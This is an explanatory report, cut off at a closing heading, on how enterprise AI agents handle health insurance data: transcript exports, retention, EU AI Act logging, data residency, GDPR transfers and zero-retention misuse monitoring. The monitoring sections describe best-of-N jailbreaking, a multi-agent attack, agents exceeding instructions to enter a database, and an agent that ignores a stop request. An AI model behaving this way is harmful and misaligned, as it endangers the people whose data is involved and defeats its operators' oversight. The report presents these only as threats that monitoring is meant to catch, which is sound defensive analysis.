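On 11 August 2026, Anthropic began to offer administrators transcripts of Claude Code and Cowork sessions that run locally on employees' computers, in a beta for customers of its Enterprise plan. Administrators get them through the Compliance API, an interface for exporting records to auditors and security teams. Each transcript contains the prompts and answers, the content of web and MCP tool calls, the times and the user's email address, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. Claude Code also stores a transcript on the user's machine, in plain text.

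At launch, the beta let administrators retrieve Claude Code sessions from employees' laptops, but not sessions run in Anthropic's cloud through Claude Code on the web. It also excluded sessions that get the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

Anthropic dates the start of a local session from the first model call it has retained, which suggests that it compiles the transcripts from the traffic reaching its servers. If so, an agent whose model also runs on the laptop would leave no such transcript. Anthropic captures local sessions only while the customer has the Compliance API switched on, and it can't fill gaps later. The table shows the retention periods from Anthropic and its lesson for administrators.

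| Record | Retention at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Local Claude Code and Cowork sessions | 6 years by default |
| The same, if the company has set its own finite period | That period, which must be at least 30 days |
| The same, for organisations set up for HIPAA, the US health privacy law | 30 days after capture |
| The same, with zero data retention | Not captured |
| Cowork sessions in the cloud | No default limit |
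| Managed Agents sessions hosted by Anthropic | Until the customer deletes them |
| Sessions that Anthropic's safety systems have flagged | Up to 2 years, even with zero data retention |

Six years is far longer than Anthropic's standard 30 days for business use of Claude Code. A company that switches on the Compliance API for its auditors should therefore check the retention setting at the same time, and tell its employees. The setting applies to the whole organisation, so shortening it for one department shortens it for everyone. Lengthening the period later does not restore records that Anthropic has already deleted.

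Collecting transcripts gives an employer little control if nobody looks at them. Anthropic tells administrators the same thing and advises them to send the transcripts to a team that already reviews security logs.

### Oversight and logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of these controls legal duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, wherever the agent runs. Article 14 requires that people can oversee such a system effectively, which includes being able to disregard its output and halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Handlers who approve letters without time to read them, or who are not allowed to reject them, would probably not meet these requirements.

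Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 19 places the same duty on providers for the logs under their control.

The Act defines a "provider" as anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The insurer may therefore be both provider and deployer if it builds its claims agent on Managed Agents, even though Anthropic supplies the model and the hosting.

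The insurer's agent might not count as high-risk. The Act's list includes AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, but does not mention AI that handles private insurance claims. The list also includes AI that helps public authorities decide who is entitled to public benefits and services, including healthcare. Germany's statutory health funds are public bodies, so one of them would be more likely to fall under the high-risk rules than a private insurer with the same agent.

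The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives companies more time to prepare by postponing sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all four of these articles. It was adopted on 8 July and took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponed sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The European Parliament said the delay was needed to have technical standards and other support in place first.

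A deployer may control a log even if another company stores it. The insurer can read, export and delete a session log on Anthropic's servers, so it would struggle to argue that the log is outside its control. It could more easily argue this about the records of Anthropic's own misuse checks, which it can't retrieve. If the insurer hosts Managed Agents itself, the session log is in its own database and the duty clearly applies.

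The six months also matter when choosing a retention period. An insurer that used Claude Code on laptops for high-risk work and set a 30-day period would lose Anthropic's copy of the transcripts five months too early. It would have to export them before then or protect the copies on the laptops from deletion.

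## Where does a hosted agent's data go, and what does a residency promise cover?

The insurer can read, export and delete its agent's session log, but Anthropic's standard service stores that log in the United States. As of November 2026, Anthropic offered no other storage region on its own platform. The log is only one of several places where a policyholder's diagnosis can end up, and a data residency promise rarely covers all of them.

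### Following one claim

When the insurer's agent processes the €1,240 physiotherapy claim on Anthropic's standard service, the diagnosis reaches the sandbox, the model and the session log. The log also stores the answer from the policy database. When the session goes idle, Anthropic also saves the state of the container, including the scan and the draft letter.

The agent may also save a note for later claims, such as how to read one clinic's bills. Anthropic stores these notes with their version history, so a diagnosis included in a note may remain in an older version after somebody corrects the note. If the insurer exports monitoring data, another copy may go to the monitoring service it has chosen, which applies its own retention rules.

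The table compares three placements. The last column assumes the insurer gets into the private beta of self-hosted Managed Agents and connects them to Claude through Amazon's European endpoint.

| Data | Everything at Anthropic | Self-hosted sandbox | Managed Agents on the insurer's servers, Claude from Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model inference | Any region, or US only | Any region, or US only | Amazon's European regions |
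| Session log | Anthropic, in the US | Anthropic, in the US | Insurer's database |
| Scan and draft letter | Anthropic's sandbox | Insurer's sandbox, but the text the agent reads also enters the log | Insurer's sandbox |
| Long-term notes | Anthropic | Anthropic, with a working copy at the insurer | Insurer |
| Policy database | Insurer; answers enter the log | Insurer; answers enter the log | Insurer; answers go to Amazon for inference |
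| Other connected services | Wherever each service keeps its data | Wherever each service keeps its data | Wherever each service keeps its data |
| Telemetry | Anthropic, and any monitoring service the insurer exports to | The same, plus the worker's logs at the insurer | Insurer, plus Amazon's logs of the model calls |
| Backups | Anthropic's, under its contract | Anthropic's and the insurer's | Insurer's |

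With a self-hosted sandbox, the diagnosis still stays in the American log, and a copy of the agent's notes may also be left on the insurer's machine. The worker normally deletes this copy at the end of a session, but if it crashes first, the copy stays there until somebody removes it.

A local agent leaves copies too. Claude Code saves transcripts on the user's laptop and keeps them for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic.

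To delete a claim handled by a hosted agent, the insurer has to delete the session and, separately, any files it uploaded. The retention period in its Enterprise settings doesn't do this automatically, because Anthropic excludes Managed Agents from that setting, along with every feature that runs Claude Code in the cloud. At 400 claims a day and 250 working days a year, an insurer without its own deletion routine would have 100,000 sessions containing diagnoses stored in the United States after the first year.

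### Why an agent spreads data further than a chatbot

When a claims handler asks a chatbot about a physiotherapy bill, the handler decides what to paste into the question and can leave out the policyholder's name. If the handler gives the task to an agent instead, the agent decides which records to read. It opens the claim file, finds a reference to a hospital report and opens that too. The report might mention a parent's hereditary illness, which is irrelevant to the bill and concerns someone who may not even be a customer of the insurer. The agent would then send that information to the server it runs on without anyone at the insurer having chosen to share it.

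The insurer therefore can't list in advance all the data its agent will process. It can only limit what the agent can open. Websites pose the same difficulty. In its advice on network settings, Anthropic recommends a fixed list of permitted addresses unless the agent has to reach sites "you cannot list in advance", and warns that without such a list, anything in the sandbox can leave it.

An agent also passes what it has found to outside services. If it searches the web for the usual price of a rare treatment in a small town, the query may reveal who the patient is, and the website it opens may log the request. Zero data retention does not prevent this, because Anthropic can make that commitment only for its own systems and excludes outside websites, tools and integrations.

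Each company in the chain can keep a different part of the data. Cursor, for example, has agreements under which the model companies do not store its customers' prompts or code. But according to a reply in its forum thread *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, Cursor itself stores its cloud agents' transcripts and snapshots of their virtual machines, because the agents could not work without them. A customer who read only those agreements would wrongly conclude that nobody keeps the code.

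A copy can also remain after the original is deleted. Claude Tag is an Anthropic agent that takes part in Slack conversations. According to Anthropic, if somebody deletes a Slack message that the agent has already read, the message stays in the agent's transcript. The same applies to files and to messages from guests from outside the company. If a clinic withdrew a report it had sent to the wrong place, the insurer could delete it from the claims system, but its text would remain in the session log.

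### Where the model runs and where the data stays

Anthropic has separate settings for inference and storage. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, the inference setting can be "us" or "global". The default is "global", which allows the model to run in any region with available capacity. The only option for storage is the United States. The storage setting also determines where the service converts images and runs code, which matters for an insurer that receives its claims as scans.

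Restricting inference to the United States adds 10% to the standard price of Claude 4.6 and later models. The surcharge also applies to Managed Agents.

An operator can attach the inference setting to a particular agent. According to *Data residency* (Avilla, 2026), the service checks the setting when the operator saves the agent, when a session starts and at every turn. If an administrator later forbids the region, even a running session can't continue. But if an operator switches the agent to a newer model without specifying the region again, the update clears the setting. The agent then uses the default for the whole workspace, the customer's separate area on the platform, so the insurer should set that default as well.

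For a European customer the setting has another limit: it can keep inference inside the United States, but not inside Europe.

### Can Anthropic's hosted agent run in Europe?

Anthropic's page for customers with regional requirements, *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*, advertises European storage and inference through Amazon and Google. Anthropic names the European Parliament as a customer that used Claude through Amazon to make 2.1 million archive documents more accessible. The offer covers calls to the model but not the hosted agent service, which is available only on platforms that Anthropic operates itself. None of those platforms offers a European region.

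The table shows the position in November 2026. Amazon and Google each sell Claude in two ways, under names that are easy to confuse.

| Where the customer buys Claude | Managed Agents? | Inference | Data processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own platform | Yes | US or global | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Yes | US or global | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Yes | US or global | Anthropic |
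| Amazon Bedrock | No | EU available, for 10% more | AWS |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | No | EU available, for 10% more | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | No | Europe "coming soon" | Anthropic |

Claude Platform on AWS is the most likely to mislead a European buyer. Customers assign each workspace to one of Amazon's commercial regions, which include Frankfurt, but the region only determines which address they connect to, not where the model runs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, customers can still only choose between running inference in the United States and running it worldwide. For workspaces created before 18 September 2026, Anthropic may also process and store data outside Amazon's infrastructure. The October version of Anthropic's *Data residency* adds that Managed Agents sessions on this platform are stored in the United States, so an insurer with a Frankfurt workspace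 could still have its customers' diagnoses stored there.

On Bedrock, Amazon operates the model, and Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines it runs on. Neither Bedrock's current interface nor its older one supports Managed Agents, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* and *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)*. The Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud doesn't support them either, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*.

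"EU" on these services usually means a group of regions. A request that the insurer sends to Amazon's Frankfurt region may go to another European region for inference. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* explains that stored data stays in the original region by default, but that anything Amazon keeps for detecting abuse is stored where the inference took place. The regions with an "EU" endpoint for Claude include London and Zurich, which are not in the EU. If the insurer's rules require processing in the EU or in Germany, it has to check where its requests can go. Anthropic marks only Stockholm and Ireland as European regions where Claude can run without cross-region routing, so a "Germany only" rule would exclude this service.

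Google's single-region endpoints are similarly limited to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, so customers who want a newer one have to use either the EU-wide or the global endpoint. Google Cloud's *Where your data lives and is processed* states that global endpoints do not guarantee data residency.

Microsoft's customers are still waiting for Claude to be hosted in Europe. In July 2026, InfoQ (2026) reported that a question on Microsoft's support forum about the date for European hosting had gone unanswered since April. Thomas Walawgo, an IT architect in outpatient cancer care, explained that his organisation uses OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud because it needs guaranteed inference in the EU. He asked whether Claude would come with the same guarantee and received no reply. In November, Anthropic still listed Europe as "coming soon" for Microsoft, but further down the same page it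 told customers that they could already select European deployment on Microsoft's cloud.

The insurer can still run a hosted agent with Claude in Europe if it gives up Anthropic's standard service. Amazon's AgentCore has been available in Frankfurt and Ireland since October 2025, according to AWS, and works with Bedrock models. The insurer could run its own agent loop there and call Claude through the EU endpoint, but it would have to handle session storage and crash recovery itself. With the private beta of self-hosted Managed Agents, the insurer could keep Anthropic's loop but would have to run it itself.

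Anthropic charges 10 percent extra to keep inference in the United States, and Amazon and Google charge 10 percent extra to keep it in Europe. With European processing, the insurer spends more on staff time to build and maintain the rest of the agent than on the surcharge.

### The terms at OpenAI and Mistral

OpenAI goes further than Anthropic for its chat product. As of June 2026, eligible business and education customers of ChatGPT could have both storage and inference in Europe, meaning Switzerland and the European Economic Area, or EEA (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Regional storage cost nothing extra, according to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*. The storage covered conversations, uploaded files, ChatGPT's memory and the results of its data analysis tool.

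OpenAI's residency commitment excluded many of the features that make a product an agent. Codex and features still in beta were not eligible. Workspace agents were missing from the list of covered features, and OpenAI stated that new features are not covered unless listed. Data that ChatGPT sends to an outside app or MCP server falls under that service's terms.

OpenAI's guarantee for inference covers only the work of graphics processors, the chips that run the model. Other processing, including what OpenAI calls "request routing and orchestration", could still happen anywhere. An agent loop is this kind of software, running on ordinary processors, and the whole history of a task passes through it. Even if OpenAI extended the guarantee to its agents with the same wording, a diagnosis could leave Europe before reaching a model that runs in Europe.

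OpenAI's Agents API comes with a storage commitment only for the United States. European customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can get European inference for some products, but neither company offers European storage with its standard hosted agent.

By contrast, Mistral, a French developer of language models, hosted customers' data in the EU in 2025 unless they chose its American endpoint. Its terms still allowed some subcontractors to process data outside the EU under contractual safeguards. An insurer could keep its data in the EU more easily with Mistral, but it would still have to read the current list of subcontractors and check whether the model's terms also cover the agent's web search and other tools.

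### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, does not generally require companies to store personal data in the EU. It regulates who may process the data, for what purpose and for how long, and it sets conditions for sending data outside the European Economic Area. Many companies prefer European storage because it makes those conditions easier to meet, or because their customers or sector rules require it.

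The law distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor, which does so on the controller's behalf. The insurer is the controller for its claims and remains responsible for them when an agent does the work. It needs a contract that requires the processor to follow its instructions. These roles are separate from those of provider and deployer in the AI Act.

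The processor depends on where the insurer buys the model. It is Anthropic if the insurer uses Claude through Anthropic's own platform, and AWS if it uses Claude through Bedrock. With Bedrock, the insurer has to look at Amazon's terms on storage and deletion.

Processors usually hire other companies, called sub-processors. OpenAI's data processing addendum, in force since January 2026, requires it to tell customers about changes to its list of sub-processors (OpenAI, 2025). Customers then have 30 days to object. If the two sides can't resolve the objection, either can end the contract for the services concerned. This may be weak protection for an insurer whose claims department depends on the agent, since its only real alternative to accepting a new sub-processor is to replace the service.

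In the addendum's description of the data, OpenAI also writes that "no sensitive data is intended to be transferred" unless a user unexpectedly includes some in free text. But nearly every claim a health insurer handles contains a diagnosis, and the GDPR gives health data special protection. The GDPR also requires the contract to state what type of personal data the processor handles, so the insurer should have this description changed before it sends the first claim.

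The insurer's contract with the model provider probably won't cover services that the insurer connects itself, such as a mapping service that its agent sends addresses to through an MCP server. A company might need one such contract for a chatbot, but for an agent with eight connected services, it has to examine eight more recipients and update that list as employees add tools.

Policyholders also have rights over the copies. They can ask which data the insurer holds about them and who has received it, and in some cases they can demand deletion. The insurer must therefore be able to find their data in session logs, agents' notes and exported monitoring data. It can make this much easier by labelling each session with the claim number and forbidding the agent to write anything about individual policyholders in its long-term notes.

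### Sending data outside the EEA

The simplest of the GDPR's several routes for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. Switzerland and the United Kingdom have such decisions, so transfers to Amazon's regions in Zurich and London present little legal difficulty. Where there is no such decision, companies mostly use standard contractual clauses, written by the Commission, in which the recipient promises to protect the data. The sender must also assess whether the law of the recipient's country would prevent the recipient from keeping that promise. Exceptions, such as the explicit consent of the person concerned, are narrow and unsuitable for routine claims.

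Data can still leave the EEA when a customer's contract is with a European subsidiary. OpenAI's customers in the EEA sign with OpenAI Ireland, but the addendum allows the Irish company to pass data to other parts of OpenAI, using either the standard clauses or an adequacy decision. The EU's data protection authorities also generally treat access from outside the EEA as a transfer, even when the data is stored in Europe. If a provider's engineers in California can open a log in Frankfurt, the provider and its customer need a legal basis for that too.

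These rules give a European insurer a reason to pay Anthropic's surcharge for US-only inference (the "us" setting). With the "global" setting, a claim could go to any country where Anthropic has capacity, and the insurer would have to consider the law in each of them instead of only in the US.

Some national rules are stricter than the GDPR. Section 80 of the tenth book of Germany's Social Code applies to social data, which includes the claims records of the statutory health funds. A fund may hire a processor only if the processing takes place in the EU, in a country the law treats as equivalent, or in a country with an adequacy decision, so standard contractual clauses are not enough. The rule does not apply to private health insurers.

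### The Data Privacy Framework after the Latombe case

The current adequacy decision for transfers to the United States is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which the Commission adopted on 10 July 2023. It covers only American companies that have self-certified, so the insurer has to look up its provider and any American sub-processors on the US Department of Commerce's public list.

The framework is the third of its kind. The EU's Court of Justice struck down its predecessors, Safe Harbour in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, mainly because of the powers of American intelligence agencies. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, tried to have the new decision annulled. He argued that the American body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance is not independent, and that the agencies may collect data in bulk without prior authorisation.

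The EU's General Court dismissed Latombe's case on 3 September 2025, so the framework remained valid. But the court ruled only on the situation at the time of the Commission's 2023 decision, not on later changes in the United States. The Commission has to monitor those changes and can suspend or amend its decision. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice at the end of October 2025. The appeal does not suspend the framework, but a company that relies on it has reason to follow the case.

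An annulment would affect private and statutory health insurers in Germany differently. A private insurer could try to continue with standard contractual clauses, as many companies did after 2020, but it would have to reassess American law in light of the judgment. A statutory fund would not have that option under section 80. If it used Anthropic's standard hosted agent, the fund would have to stop sending it claims, possibly at once, because the Court of Justice allowed no grace period when it annulled Privacy Shield. A fund considering such a service should therefore know beforehand how its staff would process claims without it.

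## Can a provider monitor agents for misuse without keeping customers' data?

A European insurer would have fewer data transfers to justify if its American provider stored none of its data. Many regulated companies therefore ask for zero data retention, but this also prevents the provider from seeing some kinds of misuse.

Suppose a criminal steals a claims handler's login at the hypothetical insurer and has the agent open 30 well-known people's claims in a week. Each session stays within the insurer's limit of one policyholder's records. The theft can be detected only by comparing the 30 sessions, which a provider can't do if it discards each one after answering.

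Some attackers spread their work over many sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each version had an independent 1-in-500 chance, the probability that at least one of 500 versions would succeed is 1 − (499/500)^500, or about 63 percent. A filter that checks each request in isolation can't detect the repetition, but one that keeps a record of earlier requests could block the account after 20 versions.

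An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions a system that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop, a problem that checking any single step might miss.

### What zero data retention leaves out

Even under its older zero-retention arrangement, which it now calls Legacy ZDR, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety checks and uses them to enforce its rules. It can also keep the text if the law requires it or if its safety software flags a session.

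Anthropic usually accepts a request even if it uses a feature that the zero-retention arrangement excludes. The data then falls under that feature's retention rules. For example, recent versions of Anthropic's web search tool run code to filter the results, so zero retention doesn't cover them unless the customer turns the filtering off. An insurer could sign a zero-retention contract and still leave data at Anthropic because a programmer accepted a default setting.

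### The 30-day rule and the objections to it

By 2 April 2026, Anthropic had completed an internal report on how new data retention rules could improve its safeguards. From 9 June, it required all prompts and outputs for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, to be stored for 30 days. In early December, these were versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and did not include the Opus, Sonnet or Haiku models.

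The rule applied wherever customers bought these models, although Amazon and Google kept the data from their own sales in their own environments. It changed things only for organisations with zero data retention, since Anthropic already stored other customers' conversations. Those organisations could accept storage in one workspace and keep zero retention in the rest.

By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers could open it in controlled circumstances, such as after an automatic flag, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

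Many regulated companies still found this too much. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, they generally saw the security value of retention, but a company that lets another vendor store sensitive data has to notify its own customers and amend contracts. Some rules also limit who may read privileged legal material or reports on drug safety, and Anthropic's reviewers, however carefully selected, work for another company.

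OpenAI took advantage of this on 19 August, when it previewed Private Safety Processing and remarked, without naming Anthropic, that some recent models could be used only if customers let the provider retain sensitive content. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes this as a retreat after pushback from business customers. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ordinary zero retention.

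Anthropic has since got further than OpenAI. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The system is in public beta for eligible organisations that buy Claude from Anthropic, Amazon or Google, and Microsoft's platform is due to follow. OpenAI had planned to start its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By 5 December it appeared to have announced neither, so outsiders know about its system mainly from the August preview.

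### How Private Safety Processing is meant to work

OpenAI's existing safety checks assess each request from a customer's software by itself. The new system also checks related requests together. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest preparations for a cyberattack.

This comparison requires the content to be stored somewhere. With zero data retention, it stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store it on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

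OpenAI's software analyses the content in either place. If it finds a suspicious pattern, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity, which they use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates with its own records and can send OpenAI some of the content, for example to appeal against a decision.

OpenAI's staff can't view flagged content, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. American law requires the company to report apparent cases, so it keeps these images and has people review them. Private Safety Processing does not cover consumer versions of ChatGPT, which never had zero retention.

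### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Under EFS, prompts and answers go to a storage account that the customer rents from Amazon or Google. The customer sets the access rules, holds the encryption keys and can see who has opened the data. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy once the transfer is complete.

Anthropic's software then examines a moving window of recent traffic. It looks for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that exceed their instructions, for example by exploiting a vulnerability to enter an internal database. If it finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", a report that contains neither prompts nor answers. The customer's security team can retrieve the report from its storage account or feed it into its usual security software, but the team has to look up the underlying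 conversations itself.

For customers who get Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed service, the cloud company runs these safeguards in its own environment. If an insurer used Bedrock to keep inference in Europe, Amazon would therefore monitor its use.

The customer's own storage, its own keys and fully automated review are separate options, and a company that uses EFS may not have switched on all three. The insurer's policyholders would therefore learn little from knowing only that it uses EFS. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

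Anthropic promised that the options would not affect the model's behaviour, price or usage limits, but they do affect some features. With EFS zero retention, Anthropic refuses new batch jobs, which process many requests together later. A customer that uses its own key also loses structured outputs (answers in a guaranteed format) when it works with a Covered Model. This would affect the insurer if its software expects each decision in fixed fields such as "amount" and "reason".

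| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status on 5 December 2026 | In force for Covered Models, with exceptions for eligible customers | Preview, with no sign of a wider launch | Public beta |
| Where the content stays | Anthropic, or the cloud company that sells the model | Customer's infrastructure; encrypted storage at OpenAI in development | Customer's cloud account |
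| Who controls the keys | Eligible customers can add their own | Customer | Customer, if it chooses this option |
| What the provider's staff see after a flag | The content, through approved reviewers | Category and severity | No content, if review is fully automated |
| Who investigates | Anthropic | Customer | Customer |
| Exceptions | Flagged content and legal duties | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Legal duties; possibly flagged content |

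The last entry is uncertain because two of Anthropic's statements are hard to reconcile. Its general terms allow it to keep flagged sessions for up to two years "regardless of arrangement", but flags under EFS are supposed to go to the customer without Anthropic keeping the conversation. An insurer should have its contract specify which applies.

### Why hosted agents fit zero retention badly

Anthropic's Managed Agents can't delete a session's log after each answer, because it uses the log to resume work. Anthropic's list of eligible features excludes even features that store data for a much shorter time. The table covers parts that an agent commonly needs.

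| What the agent uses | Eligible for zero retention? | What remains at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls that resend the whole history | Yes | Nothing after the answer, apart from the exceptions |
| A command line on the customer's machine | Yes | Nothing from the tool itself |
| A conversation held at Anthropic between calls | No | Encrypted text in memory, for up to an hour after its last use |
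| A sandbox at Anthropic for running code | No | Container data, for up to 30 days |
| Files uploaded to Anthropic | No | The files, until they expire or the customer deletes them |
| A Managed Agents session at Anthropic | No | The transcript, until the customer deletes it |

A conversation fails the test even if Anthropic holds it only in memory and never writes it to disk. An agent qualifies more easily if the customer keeps its history and resends it with each call, as with Codex.

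Customers can still use most ineligible features if they accept that Anthropic will store the data. But under EFS, the hosted Managed Agents service does not run sessions at all if an organisation has zero retention or has turned off human review by Anthropic. If an insurer adopted EFS to protect its claims, its hosted claims agent would therefore stop working.

Legacy ZDR still allows zero retention for customers that host Managed Agents themselves, but it excludes Covered Models unless Anthropic expressly authorises them. The insurer could therefore use the self-hosted service with an Opus model and zero retention. It is less clear whether the insurer could do the same with Fable 5.2. EFS covers ordinary model requests, which are what the self-hosted server sends to Claude, but Anthropic lists the exception for self-hosted agents only under Legacy ZDR.

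If the insurer needs both a Covered Model and zero retention today, the best-documented option is to write its own agent loop and send the full history with every request. It would then have to do much of the work it wanted to avoid by choosing a hosted agent.

This conflict may be temporary. EFS already writes safety data to the customer's storage account, and a provider could in principle keep the session log there too. The provider's agent loop would load the log when needed and discard it afterwards. The customer would have to keep that account available at all times, because an outage would stop the agent.

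### Has the provider given up access?

A provider's software can't find patterns in encrypted text unless something decrypts it first. When Anthropic's systems analyse conversations in the insurer's storage account, they process the decrypted diagnoses, even though Anthropic keeps no copy and its employees have no access.

The customer gains some power because it can withdraw the key or close the account, and its access log should show when the monitoring software read the data. Under the 30-day rule, the customer relied much more on Anthropic to delete the text and control its reviewers. But either step would also end the monitoring that access to the Covered Models depends on, so the customer couldn't keep using those models as before.

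Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks OpenAI's design is feasible but hard to verify, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). A customer can inspect its own storage but cannot easily check that OpenAI's software sends out only a category and a severity. A free-text field in the alert could reveal a patient's name.

Hardware could provide part of the proof. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposes combining confidential computing with remote attestation. With confidential computing, the processor protects data even from the machine's operator, and with remote attestation, the hardware produces signed evidence of which software is running. Tetali argues that such methods offer stronger guarantees than a written policy. Neither company promised attestation when it announced its system.

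Tetali also lists software updates among the open problems. A safety team has to change its detection rules when attackers change their methods, and each change produces a new program that customers have to trust. If customers could read the rules, they could check them for unwanted access, but an attacker with a customer account could read them too. An independent auditor might be a reasonable compromise, though customers would then have to trust the auditor.

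Even with "zero data retention", the GDPR's rules on contracts and transfers still apply to the insurer, because automated analysis counts as processing even if the software keeps nothing. Under Legacy ZDR, the model request left no stored text in ordinary cases, but EFS requires the customer to store it. The insurer therefore has a new copy of every claim, which it has to protect, delete on time and search when a policyholder asks for their data.

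### Will customers investigate their own staff?

Customers have a strong interest in following up some of these alerts. If a thief uses a handler's login, or an agent enters a database without permission, the insurer is the victim. The insurer also knows more than the provider. A reviewer at Anthropic could see that the agent opened 30 claims, but a supervisor at the insurer could find out whether those claims had been assigned to the handler.

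The insurer may be less eager to investigate if the suspect is a senior employee or if an inquiry could lead to a fine. In the worst case, the company itself is misusing the model and receives the warning about its own conduct. OpenAI has some protection against this because it also learns the category and severity of the suspected misuse and can act against the account. Anthropic's September announcement emphasises that flags go directly to the customer, but does not explain when Anthropic would step in if the customer ignored them.

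Both systems are for eligible business customers, so a criminal can't get access simply by opening an account. Approval reduces the risk from sham companies, but it does little about a dishonest employee at a real company or a thief who has taken over an employee's account.

Customers' capacity to investigate alerts may matter as much as their willingness to do so. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers have to staff the alert queue themselves. Anthropic developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and all the American banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Such companies already have security teams that investigate employees, but a small insurer might have one administrator who reads the alerts between other tasks.

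In a hypothetical year, one of the insurer's roughly 100,000 sessions involves serious misuse. The software catches it but also wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000, so the insurer gets about 100 false alarms along with the one real case. That is only about two alerts a week, but an employee who has dismissed dozens of them may dismiss the real one too. Neither company gave a false-alarm rate when it announced its system.

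The insurer also sees only its own part of an attack. If an attacker used stolen accounts at ten companies, each company might find one odd session and close the case. The provider's software could connect the sessions only if it could compare signals from different customers. Anthropic has argued that effective detection has to link activity across accounts, but it does not explain in its announcement whether EFS does this across customers that hold separate keys.

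### What the provider no longer learns

Anthropic concedes that human review of flagged cases helps confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. Under EFS the reviewer works for the customer, so Anthropic may never find out which flags were correct. It has also promised not to use the content to train its models or the classifiers that detect misuse. If the classifiers keep flagging a hospital's virus research as weapons work, the hospital has to report the mistake or put up with the false alarms.

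OpenAI's monitoring might assign the same category and severity to a legitimate security company testing its clients' networks as to a criminal. OpenAI can ask the customer for evidence before blocking the account, but an attacker could keep working in the meantime. If OpenAI blocks the account first, it may interrupt an innocent customer's work. A reviewer with access to the conversation could sometimes tell the two apart in minutes.

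Before Anthropic announced EFS, Gogia said the two companies disagreed about who should hold the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the details of the case and the provider to keep the alert. Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position. Gogia thinks investigations are still necessary under zero retention, but the customer has to do them.

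Some of that work is hard to move. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own stored records for similar behaviour and found incidents that nobody had noticed. Its staff could not do the same with conversations in customers' accounts. If they learned of a new kind of attack, they could update the monitoring software to look for it, but they would need customers' help to find older cases. Only customers that had kept the old conversations could help.

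## Can a foreign government read a European customer's data or cut off its agents?

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards leaves the insurer's conversations in storage rented from Amazon or Google. But Amazon, Google and Anthropic are all American companies, and an order from American authorities could force one of them to hand over a policyholder's diagnosis or could stop the agent from working.

These risks need different precautions. If the insurer encrypts its archive with a key that only it holds, the provider can't give anyone a readable copy, but the agent still stops if the provider withdraws the model. If the insurer keeps a second provider ready, it can carry on after a cut-off, but two companies may then hold its data.

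### What American investigators can demand

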